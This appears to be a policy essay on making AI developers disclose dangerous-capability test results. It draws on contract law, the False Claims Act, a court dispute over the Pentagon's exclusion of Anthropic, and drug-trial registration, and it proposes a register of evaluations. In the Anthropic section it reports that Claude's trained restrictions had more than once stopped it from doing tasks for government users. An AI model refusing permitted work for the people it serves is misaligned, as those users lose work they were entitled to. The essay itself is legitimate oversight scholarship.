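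Even a protected researcher may not know whom to tell. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and many companies build apps on the same model without disclosing it. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive standard reports and pass them to every affected developer, host and agency. It would decide how long to keep sensitive flaws secret and publish the reports afterwards. Developers would find it harder to conceal flaws because no single developer would control who hears about a report. In 2024, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues suggested a federal coordinator with much the same job, but mainly for dangerous capabilities rather than all flaws.

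### Why not pay developers for their own findings?

When q is 8%, the developer in the running example needs a reward of $2 million before it will report. But if the regulator pays per report and the model can attack 40 programs, the developer can file 40 reports and collect $80 million. The regulator could avoid this by paying only once for each type of danger in each model.

A single payment can still reward a developer for creating a dangerous capability. Training a throwaway model to be good at hacking might cost $500,000, and reporting it would not delay a launch because the developer never meant to sell it. No single payment would work, because the regulator would need to pay more than $2 million to bring out the real finding and less than $500,000 to avoid rewarding manufactured ones. Limiting rewards to models already scheduled for release would help, because a manufactured danger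 would then put a launch at risk, but a developer could still train a dangerous capability into a model it had privately decided to cancel.

Paying developers to run a test is safer than paying them for what they find. A developer could receive a fixed sum for running a prescribed test and handing over the complete log, whether or not the test revealed a danger. This makes testing cheaper without making dangerous results profitable. The payment doesn't persuade a developer to hand over a log when doing so would cost it $50 million, so the regulator still needs audits, informants and penalties.

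### Estimating what remains hidden

Reports from outsiders can also show roughly how much a developer has left out. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a developer reports 20 dangerous abilities in a model and outsiders independently find 15, of which 6 are the same. The developer had therefore reported 40% of what the outsiders found. If it also reported 40% of everything there is to find, the total is

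20 / 0.40 = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

The two lists together contain 29 different abilities (20 + 15 − 6), so about 21 appear on neither.

The estimate assumes that the developer and the outsiders study the same version of the model and agree on what counts as one ability. Without that agreement, a developer that splits one ability into several reports will distort the count. The estimate also assumes that outsiders are no more or less likely to find an ability because the developer has reported it.

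That last assumption often fails because some dangers are easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 10 obvious dangers and 240 obscure ones. The developer reports 8 obvious and 12 obscure dangers, while outsiders find 7 obvious and 8 obscure ones. The lists again have 20 and 15 entries, with an average overlap of 6 (5.6 obvious and 0.4 obscure). The formula still gives 50, but the true total is 250. Sorting dangers by type and difficulty before counting reduces this error, though it can't reveal abilities that neither side knows how to test for.

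Bounties that reward only new findings cause the opposite error. If outsiders avoid what the developer has already reported and the overlap falls to 3, the estimate doubles to 100. The regulator should keep the developer's list secret until the outsiders have finished, and pay something for duplicates, since the estimate depends on them. It should also fix the developer's list in advance. If the developer could see the outsiders' list and add the 9 abilities it had missed, it would have 29 reports and an overlap of 15. The estimate would then be 29, implying that nothing remained to be found.

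Small numbers add uncertainty even when the assumptions hold. The overlap could easily have been 4 or 8 by chance instead of 6, which would have given an estimate of 75 or 38.

A developer may not have reported an ability because it never found it or because it hid it. To tell which, auditors can search the developer's logs for the 9 abilities that only outsiders reported. If they find that the developer already knew about 3 of them, and those 9 are typical of the estimated 30 that it didn't report, then it is hiding about 10.

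## Making disclosure a condition of government contracts

A government can write disclosure duties into its contracts with AI labs without waiting for a legislature. As a customer, it can refuse to buy until a lab hands over its logs, whereas a regulator that suspects a lab of hiding capabilities can demand only what the law allows.

Setting contract terms can be much faster than passing a law. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many American federal agencies, issued its first draft of an AI clause on 6 March 2026. The final version took effect on 19 October, when the House had still not voted on Congress's AI bills.

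A contract can also cover more than the incident laws do, including unreleased models and findings that have harmed nobody, because the supplier has agreed to the terms. However, an agency can drop a clause as easily as it adopted one. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the GSA clause remains policy only until the agency rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking.

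### Truthful pricing

American agencies have required suppliers to disclose information honestly since long before AI. Under a 1962 law, originally called the Truth in Negotiations Act, a company negotiating a large contract without competition usually has to hand over its cost or pricing data and certify that the data were accurate, complete and current when the two sides agreed on the price.

Suppose a manufacturer of aircraft parts tells the Pentagon that a component will cost $10 million and doesn't mention that it has a quote for $7 million. If the price includes a 10% markup for profit, the Pentagon overpays by $3.3 million. If the Pentagon finds out, it can cut the price by that amount and charge interest. If the manufacturer knew its data were defective, it owes another $3.3 million. The manufacturer can't defend itself by arguing that the Pentagon would have had to pay the same price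 anyway because nobody else makes the part.

The law covers facts, including those behind a supplier's judgments, but not the judgments themselves. An AI clause could copy this distinction. A developer would then have to hand over the log of a working attack even if it believed its safeguards made the attack harmless. Chemical companies gave EPA roughly that excuse for not disclosing their studies.

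The price cut is a weak deterrent, though. If a supplier that gets caught only has to return the $3.3 million, it risks losing little more than the interest. Even if it has to pay twice the overcharge, cheating is profitable on average when the chance of discovery is below 50%. The law also exempts commercial products and services, so agencies can seldom use it to get data about AI models that developers sell to the public.

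### The 2008 disclosure rule

Until late 2008, the Pentagon invited contractors to report their own wrongdoing but did not require it. LegiStorm's *DOD Procurement* (1996), a summary of a congressional audit, reports that 48 of the 100 largest military contractors had disclosed fraud under this programme. But the total number of disclosures was small, and the government recovered less than $100,000 in 63% of cases. Cases took an average of 2.8 years to close.

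Since December 2008, federal contractors have had to disclose credible evidence of fraud, bribery and certain other crimes connected with their contracts, as well as violations of the False Claims Act. They report to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, and send a copy to the official who manages the contract. According to the rule's text on CustomsMobile, the government can bar a company from new contracts if its senior people knowingly fail to disclose such evidence or significant overpayments, even if its existing contracts lack the disclosure clause. The duty ends three years after the final payment.

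The rule brought in a steady but modest number of reports. The Pentagon's inspector general received 56 in about the first eight months, according to Government Executive's *Contractor reports of violations flowing into Defense IG's office* (2009). Officials settled most of them by adjusting contracts or bills, and referred fewer than ten to investigators. GSA's inspector general had received 59 by June 2012 (Miller, 2012, *The Federal Acquisition Regulation Mandatory Disclosure Rule Program*). A fact sheet from the Pentagon's inspector general (DoW OIG, 2026) lists 410 disclosures but doesn't give the period they cover.

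Contractors returned more than $200 million in the rule's first decade, according to Bloomberg's *Defense Contractors Return $200 Million in Self-Reporting Waste*. The Pentagon spent over $3 trillion on contracts in that time, so contractors returned less than ten cents for every $1,000. The inspector general's office gave "labor mischarging or timecard fraud" as examples of what the repayments were for. Similarly, companies mostly reported paperwork violations under EPA's Audit Policy. The figures don't measure how much fraud companies still hide or how much the rule prevented. But they give little reason to expect that a duty to disclose will, by itself, get companies to reveal their most valuable secrets.

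The deadline is also vague. The rule requires "timely" disclosure without defining the word, and it gives companies time to investigate whether the evidence is credible, according to training slides from ACC (2019), an association of company lawyers. An AI lab with the same freedom could keep investigating until after it had launched the model.

The rule wouldn't cover the $50 million finding, because a developer that keeps quiet about a model's hacking ability hasn't necessarily defrauded anyone. DoD OIG's *Contractor Disclosure Program* describes the nearest equivalent, an option for Pentagon contractors to report suspected counterfeit or defective parts. For silence about a finding to count as fraud, the government must first require the developer to state that it has nothing left to report.

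### How a false certificate becomes expensive

Suppose a developer certifies every quarter that it has reported all its dangerous findings, and then bills the government. If the developer knowingly made a false certification, the bill may be a false claim under the False Claims Act. In that case, the developer owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

Whistleblowers who sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act receive 15–25% of the money recovered if the Justice Department takes over the case, and 25–30% if it doesn't. In fiscal 2024 they filed 979 lawsuits, and the government recovered more than $2.9 billion under the Act.

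The outcome of an AI case would probably depend on how much the government had lost. Suppose an agency pays $40 million for a model but would have paid only $30 million if it had known about the hidden ability. The loss is $10 million, so triple damages come to $30 million. If a court decides that the agency would not have bought the model had it known, and that the model was worth nothing to it, triple damages come to $120 million. The engineer in the earlier example needed an award of $16 million. The minimum share of 15% would be enough if damages were $120 million, since it would come to $18 million, but even a 30% share of $30 million would be only $9 million.

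Two legal details affect how an agency should write the certificate. First, the Act treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, so a developer that certifies without checking its own logs can be liable. Second, the Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a false statement creates liability under the Act only if it is material to the government's decision to pay. If the government keeps paying a supplier it knows is breaking a requirement, courts may conclude that the requirement wasn't material. An agency that ignores late or incomplete reports could therefore lose its strongest remedy.

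The Act also offers a discount for self-reporting. A company that comes forward within 30 days of learning about a violation, before any case has begun, and cooperates fully may owe only double damages. This is too small a discount for most secrets. If the government's loss is D, confessing costs 2D and staying silent costs 3D times the chance of discovery, so confessing pays only if that chance is at least two-thirds. (The Justice Department can agree to accept less.)

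### What governments ask AI suppliers to disclose

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to get more documentation, such as model cards, from suppliers of language models. It was carrying out an executive order against ideological bias in AI that the government buys, so dangerous capabilities weren't its main concern.

The GSA clause goes further. It applies when an agency buys a language model, or a product that depends on one, and the model handles government data. A supplier must tell the government within seven days about a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails, or makes the model less accurate or capable. It must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Will reports that the government can also test the model for safety and suspend its use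 at any time.

Probably none of these duties would cover the $50 million finding. A model that learns to break into computers has become more capable, but its guardrails may be as strong as before. The clause also applies to the model the government is buying, while the most dangerous model may be one the developer uses only internally. The government's own tests could reveal a hidden ability, but only in the model it can access.

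Suppliers may also try to withhold test logs as trade secrets. The June draft exempted source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A contract meant to reveal findings should therefore explicitly require suppliers to disclose test logs.

Other governments have mostly written purchasing terms for ordinary uses of AI. The EU has published voluntary model contract clauses under which suppliers document a system's risks, data and intended use. British guidance suggests that public buyers ask bidders whether they used AI to write their bids or will use it to provide the service. Neither is designed to reveal dangerous abilities in a general-purpose model.

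### A sample clause

The clause below combines the certificate from truthful pricing law with a trigger that doesn't depend on the supplier's opinion of the risk.

1. The supplier must report when any of its staff record that a model it has trained, released or not, has for the first time produced a working attack on widely used software, passed a weapons test listed in the annex, or entered a computer system without permission.
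2. The supplier must send a short notice within 72 hours of that record, and the full test log within 15 days. The log must include the model version, the tools and the token budget.
3. With each quarterly bill, a named executive must certify that the supplier has run every test in the annex and reported every result covered by paragraph 1. The agency pays only on the strength of this certificate.
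4. If a report is late, the agency withholds 10% of each payment until it arrives. If the supplier knowingly conceals a result, the agency may end the contract and recommend excluding the supplier from future ones.
5. The agency may not end the contract or exclude the supplier because of a finding that the supplier reported on time. It may restrict its own use of the model until the supplier has dealt with the danger.
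6. Reports go to the agency and to a civilian office that can test models. The agency may not use paragraph 4 in a dispute about anything other than disclosure.

The words "for the first time" keep the number of reports manageable, since a single experiment can produce well over a hundred working attacks. The annex stops a supplier from avoiding reports by not testing. The agency needs experts to update the annex regularly.

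The 10% in paragraph 4 is meant to address carelessness. On a contract that pays $50 million a year, it comes to $5 million a year, which wouldn't persuade any developer to disclose a secret worth $50 million. Getting a developer to disclose a secret like that depends on the threat of losing the contract.

### When losing the contract is enough

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Suppose the developer in the running example has such a contract and would lose all $200 million if someone discovered the hidden finding. If reporting costs nothing except the $50 million gain from hiding, the reporting condition becomes

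50 ≤ q × 200

The developer therefore reports only if q is at least 25%. Audits with a 10% chance of discovery aren't enough on their own, but adding the ten employees from the earlier example raises q to about 34%, which is enough.

A developer that loses a contract with a headline value of $200 million may lose much less than that, because it no longer has to pay for doing the work. The loss is also smaller late in the contract, when less money is still due.

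| What the developer loses if discovered | Loss | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole $200 million | $200 million | 25% |
| The second half of the contract | $100 million | 50% |
| The $80 million profit on $200 million of sales | $80 million | 63% |
| The whole $200 million, plus $120 million in triple damages | $320 million | 16% |

A developer loses still more if it is excluded from future contracts. Formal exclusion, called *debarment*, usually lasts up to three years and applies across the federal government. Officials may use it only to protect the government, not to punish, so a company that has replaced the responsible executives and improved its controls can argue that it is now trustworthy. A developer may reasonably expect this argument to succeed.

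Paragraph 5 of the sample clause matters as much as the penalty. Suppose an honest report has a 30% chance of alarming the agency into cancelling the contract. Reporting then costs the developer another $60 million on average, for a total of $110 million, and q has to be at least 55%.

### Where buying power runs out

The largest labs may not care enough about government sales to disclose what they find. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $200 million contract is 1% of a year's sales. Losing it wouldn't deter that developer from hiding a finding to gain $1 billion, even if discovery were certain. Developers can also decline to bid, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. The government would then learn nothing from them. Buyers could strengthen the deterrent by adopting the same clause across agencies, states and allied countries, so that a developer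 caught hiding a finding from one buyer risked losing its contracts with all of them.

Exclusion also hurts the agency. Only a few companies sell frontier models, and staff who have built their work around one of them can't switch quickly. A developer that knows this will discount the threat. If it thinks the agency would carry out the threat only 30% of the time, its expected loss from exclusion falls from $200 million to $60 million, and q has to be at least 83%. Agencies could make the threat more believable by keeping a second supplier ready, though this costs more.

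When a developer reports a finding under a classified contract, the report may never reach civilian regulators, other labs or the companies whose software is at risk. A military customer may prefer this, because a model that can break into computers is useful to it. The sample clause therefore also sends reports to a civilian office. That office would need staff with security clearances, and permission to warn people without explaining how it learned of the risk.

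### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Officials may also use the power to exclude a supplier for purposes unrelated to disclosure. The clearest recent example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude.

Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new language. Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department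 ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth relied on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude technology suppliers to protect national security. The law defines supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise manipulate" it to spy on users or disrupt its operation. The agency head must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier has a right to notice and a chance to respond, though the agency can delay both in an emergency.

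On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Department of War's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's control over Claude was a risk in itself. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. The judges rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because they concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

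The department had a real concern, because an army needs to know whether its software will work during an operation. It could have met that concern by buying from another supplier. The supply-chain designation went further by also covering contractors that use Claude in their work for the department. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, objects that the decision broadens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors with more uncertainty.

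The courts haven't settled the matter. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

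The case gives developers a reason to be less open with the government, even though nobody accused Anthropic of hiding a finding. The majority quoted explanations by Amodei and Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, when it described how Claude's restrictions work. A lawyer at another lab could reasonably advise against volunteering how much control the lab keeps over its model, or how often the model refuses an order.

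Unrelated disputes also weaken the penalty for hiding. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that it will lose its $200 million contract over something else, whatever it discloses, then hiding a finding puts only $160 million at risk on average. To deter hiding, the chance of discovery then has to be at least 31% instead of 25%. Paragraph 6 of the sample clause would stop an agency from using the clause's own penalties in such a dispute, but it wouldn't stop a secretary from using the 2018 law. Congress could narrow that law's definition of supply-chain risk to sabotage and foreign interference. An agency that disliked a supplier's terms could then still refuse to buy, but it couldn't label the supplier a security risk.

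## What medicines regulation shows about forced disclosure

An agency that buys AI can withhold only its own money from a developer that won't hand over its test logs, while a medicines regulator can keep a drug off the whole market. Drug companies, like AI labs, test their own products and lose money when the results are bad. Governments have been trying to get them to disclose those results for more than sixty years.

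### Four duties

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Since 1962, companies have had to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. They must also give the FDA the results of all their main trials. This deals with weak testing, because a company can't sell a drug it hasn't tested.

Trial registration is meant to prevent companies from staying silent about their trials. Before a trial has results, the company announces it on a public register and states what it will measure. Since 2005, a committee of medical journal editors has refused to publish trials that weren't registered before the first patient enrolled, as *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 then made registration compulsory for many trials.

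The same law requires companies to publish summary results on the register, ClinicalTrials.gov. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, companies must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report results within 12 months of the last measurement of the main outcome. The results deadline limits delay, and because the company named its main outcome in advance, outsiders can catch it switching to a more flattering one.

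Once a drug is on sale, its maker must pass reports of serious harm to the regulator, and doctors and patients can send in their own. Regulators use these reports to find dangers that the trials were too small or too short to reveal.

| Duty | Failure it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Weak or missing tests | Covers only the uses the company applies for |
| Registration | Silence about a test | Exempts many early trials |
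| Publication of results | Delay and selective reporting | Regulators rarely punish lateness |
| Reports of harm after sale | Dangers the trials missed | Most harms go unreported |

Registration matters most for hidden findings, because without it nobody outside the company knows that a result is missing. For example, the developers of vilazodone, an antidepressant that FDA approved in 2011, ran seven trials comparing it with a placebo. The drug did clearly better than the placebo in two, and only those two appeared in medical journals. FDA saw all seven trials, but a doctor who relied on the journals saw only the two successes.

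### What the journals left out

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues, made this comparison for 12 older antidepressants. The researchers used FDA files to get a full list of 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, and then searched the journals for each trial.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published with that result | Published as a success instead | Unpublished |
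|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the trials in the journals, 94% looked positive, compared with 51% of those in the FDA's files. The published articles made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the full data did. The study did not establish whether companies had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them.

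Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, including vilazodone. Journals reported 7 of the 15 negative trials accurately, a much larger share than in the earlier analysis, and exaggerated the drugs' effect about half as much.

Their list also gives each trial's number in a public register, if it had one. All eight negative trials with a number were published in a journal, although two looked successful in the published version. Six of the seven without a number went unpublished. Five of those six were trials of vilazodone, so the gap may partly reflect how one drug's developers behaved. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found a similar change across drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Before the 2007 law applied, 10 of 29 unsuccessful trials went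 unpublished and journals misreported another 7. Afterwards, all six unsuccessful trials were published and journals misreported one.

### Why outsiders need the number of tests

Suppose chance moves a model's score on a hacking test up or down, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a lab runs the test five times and publishes only the lowest score, that score will be 11.6 points too low on average. A regulator that thinks the lab ran the test once will underestimate the model by that much.

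If the regulator knows there were five runs, it can add the 11.6 points back. Its remaining error then has a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, compared with 10 points for a single honest run. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) proves a general version of this result. When chance errors follow a normal distribution, a reader who knows how many results the researcher chose from learns more from the best one than from one picked at random, though with some other distributions the reader learns less. Seeing all five scores would be better still, since the error in their average has a standard deviation of only about 4.5 points, but in this example the regulator loses more accuracy from not knowing the number of runs than from not seeing the other four scores.

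*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) models a company that privately decides how many experiments to run and may withhold any result. Outsiders can't see how many it ran, so they work out how many would have been worth running and assume that any missing result is bad. The company therefore publishes everything, as in the unraveling argument. But it runs more experiments than it would if outsiders could count them, to prove that it isn't hiding failures.

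The makers of the older antidepressants evidently didn't expect doctors to be that suspicious. With a register, readers can look up the number instead of guessing it.

### Overdue results and missing fines

A register can show that a trial's results are missing, but someone still has to demand them. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used a download of the whole register from September 2019 and found 4,209 trials with results due under the 2007 law. Sponsors had reported 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% overall, including late reports. Companies met the deadline more often than universities and other sponsors, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported. This pattern would be expected if companies report routinely but withhold a few results on purpose, though the study didn't examine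 motives.

More recent figures are only a little better. FDA (2026) reported in April that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. The agency had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. The two figures differ partly because the law is so badly written that the FDA has to search a trial's files to find out whether the law covers it.

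FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for reporting trial results late, so a year's delay could cost over $3.65 million. But TranspariMED reports that the agency has never imposed such a fine. FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. By July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed no fine in any of the eight cases. Campaigners had petitioned for fines, but FDA refused in 2024, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In October 2026, it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

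Only about 3% of the preliminary warnings led to a formal notice. Either most sponsors complied once warned, or the FDA often didn't follow up. TranspariMED, which had suggested the mass reminder, says similar letters have worked well in Europe. The European Medicines Agency has also begun to enforce its own rules on publishing results, according to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026).

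Companies behave very differently when an approval is at stake. In the study of psychiatric and neurological drugs, companies posted results for all 41 trials that supported an approval and fell under the 2007 law, 32 of them within 30 days of the approval. These were trials of successful drugs, which companies are happier to discuss. Even so, a regulator that reads a company's file and can refuse its product seems to get disclosure that a theoretical fine doesn't.

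Posted results also need checking. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the register with articles in leading journals on large, late-stage trials and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of cases. Many of these discrepancies may be trivial, but nobody could have checked for them without the register.

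### Harms that nobody reports

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the harms researchers found through intensive searching with the harms reported to the authorities. In the median study, 94% of the harms had gone unreported. The figure was still 85% in studies of specific drugs known to cause specific serious harms. If 94% of cases go unreported, 60 reports represent about 1,000 cases.

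One reason is that doctors often don't suspect the drug. Victims of AI misuse will usually know even less. A company that criminals have hacked rarely learns which model helped them, and Hugging Face at first couldn't identify the model that had attacked it. So a regulator would learn about very few dangerous capabilities from reports of harm.

Regulators also have less leverage over a product that is already on sale. FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company does further studies, and Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found hundreds of these studies behind schedule. But in a study that RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, described in July 2026, companies had completed the required studies for nearly nine in ten drugs. Both can be true, because a late study may still get finished. A late test of an AI model may be useless,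 though, because models are on the market for such a short time.

### Paroxetine

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold the antidepressant paroxetine as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. In the 1990s, one of the companies that later merged into GSK tested it on teenagers with depression, and the trials didn't show that it worked. An internal memo from 1998 advised that saying so would be "commercially unacceptable".

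The FDA never approved paroxetine for patients under 18, but American doctors may prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses. According to the Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, GlaxoSmithKline promoted paroxetine for children from 1998 to 2003, partly through dinners and spa programmes for doctors. Prosecutors alleged that the company helped to publish a journal article that presented a failed trial as a success, and that it did not make data from two other failed trials available.

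In 2003, GSK gave regulators data showing that young patients on paroxetine had a higher risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour than those on a placebo. Britain's medicines regulator immediately warned doctors. CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported that someone leaked the 1998 memo in early 2004 and that it became evidence in a lawsuit by New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer. KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials* says this was the first lawsuit to argue that suppressing negative trial results is illegal.

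GSK told CBS News that it had already shared the data in posters, letters to doctors and meetings. It settled within months for $2.5 million and agreed to put summaries of all its trials since December 2000 on a public register. No other major drug company had agreed to disclose all its studies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies*.

In Britain, GSK paid nothing. *Seroxat and the suppression of clinical trial data* reports that the regulator investigated for four and a half years and decided in March 2008 not to prosecute because the law had been too unclear. The trade magazine Chemist + Druggist explained that companies didn't have to report safety information from tests outside a drug's licensed uses. Paroxetine (Seroxat) had no licence for children.

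GSK (2008) insisted that it had acted properly. According to Medical News Today, it argued that none of its nine trials had shown a meaningful increase in suicidal thinking on its own, and that the risk appeared only when all nine were combined. The British regulator agreed about the statistics. If they were right, that is another reason to collect every result in one place, since outsiders could then have combined the trials themselves.

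The American case ended in 2012, when GSK pleaded guilty to three charges and paid $3 billion, mostly over other drugs. The Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012) lists the criminal fine for paroxetine as $159.8 million. GSK also paid $1.04 billion to settle civil claims about the marketing of nine drugs, including paroxetine. That settlement ended four whistleblower lawsuits. According to Spitzer's complaint, prescriptions of paroxetine to children for mood disorders brought in about $55 million in 2002. The criminal fine therefore equaled about three years of those sales, and GSK paid it nine years after the promotion stopped.

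Other terms of the settlement may have mattered more than the fine. GSK had to publish all its human studies and its trial plans, and it could take back up to three years of bonuses from executives involved in serious misconduct. In *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Le Noury and colleagues independently reanalysed the trial behind the misleading article, using GSK's own records. They concluded that paroxetine had worked no better than a placebo and had done more harm.

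### How well this transfers to AI

A pill stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, but an AI model's abilities change with updates, tools and token budgets. A test result therefore has to include the exact version and set-up tested, and it should expire when either changes substantially.

Psychiatrists mostly measured depression with a few standard questionnaires, so the FDA could judge all 74 antidepressant trials in much the same way. Tests for dangerous capabilities have no common measures like these. One safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* sets aside some capabilities that may "need more research and threat modeling before they can be measured". A register can require a lab to state beforehand what score it would consider dangerous, but it can't supply a good measure.

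American law gives no regulator the power to block the sale of an AI model, as the FDA can with a drug. Such a power would also come too late for some dangers, since labs use their strongest models internally before selling them. Britain's old rule on unlicensed uses of drugs left a similar gap.

The most serious difference is probably that AI tests are easier to keep secret. A drug trial needs hospitals, an ethics committee and often hundreds of patients, so many outsiders know it took place. An AI developer can test a model overnight on its own servers for about $10 a run, and perhaps five people will know.

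AI is easier to regulate than medicines in two respects. The FDA had to write to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, whereas there are few enough frontier AI developers for a regulator to phone them all in a morning. Computers can also record every step of an AI test automatically, which hospitals cannot do when they test a medicine on a patient.

### A register of capability evaluations

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans with an authority, mainly to prevent research that the law restricts. It points out that software could do much of the screening, so approval need not take as long as it does for clinical trials. Registration would also make it hard for researchers who bypass it to claim they broke the rules by accident.

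A register of capability evaluations could expose missing results in the same way. The deadlines would have to be far shorter than the 12 months allowed for drug trials, because a lab may have replaced the model within that time.

| What the lab files | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger it will test for, a code name for the model, and the start and end dates | Before the first scored run | Everyone |
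| A fingerprint of the model, the tasks, tools, token budgets and number of attempts, and the score that would count as dangerous | Before the first scored run | The regulator |
| A short notice of any dangerous result | Within 72 hours | The regulator |
| The full logs | Within 15 days of the last run, and before any launch or wider internal use | The regulator |
| Whether the model reached the dangerous score, and any change to the plan | Within 30 days of the last run | Everyone, unless the regulator allows a delay |

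The regulator would allow a delay when publication might help attackers, for example while a software flaw remains unfixed. Tasks, transcripts and working attacks would stay confidential for as long as they were dangerous. But the public could always see that a test existed and whether its result was overdue. A lab that abandoned a test would have to explain why and hand over its existing logs, and it couldn't delete the test's entry.

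Suppose a lab registers 12 tests of a new model and files 11 results. The missing result is from the hacking test that produced the $50 million finding. An auditor reading a random sample of logs would probably miss it, but the regulator can see from the register which log to ask for. The chance of catching the lab is then close to 1, and a penalty of a little over $50 million would deter it, compared with $500 million when the chance is one in ten.

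The FDA's record suggests that the penalty should be automatic. If a lab can't launch a model while a result is overdue, no official has to decide whether to punish it, and the lab can't protect its release date by withholding the result. Blocking all such launches would require legislation, but an agency could already write its contracts to refuse payment for any model with an overdue result.

The entry itself should also show whether a result is due. If officials had to study each test to find out whether the law covered it, they would have the same trouble as the FDA. A rule could cover every scored test for a danger on a published list, on any model above a certain size.

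### Unregistered pilots

A lab could most easily get round the register by running the test privately first. Suppose it runs a hacking test with 50 million tokens per task, and the model succeeds. The lab then registers a test with 2 million tokens per task, the model fails, and the lab reports the failure on time. Every entry in the register is true, but the successful test is missing. American drug law leaves a similar gap, because it exempts the earliest drug trials and small feasibility studies of medical devices from registration, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains.

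Banning pilots would be a mistake, because researchers have to try out a test before they know whether it works. Requiring a form for every attempt would discourage the informal experiments that often reveal a danger first. Instead, the testing software could register pilots automatically, sending the regulator the time, the model's fingerprint and the name of the task set whenever it scores a model on a dangerous task. The lab wouldn't have to file a plan or any results unless the model did something dangerous. But if a lab did ten private runs with large budgets in the week before a small official test, the regulator would notice and could ask for the logs.

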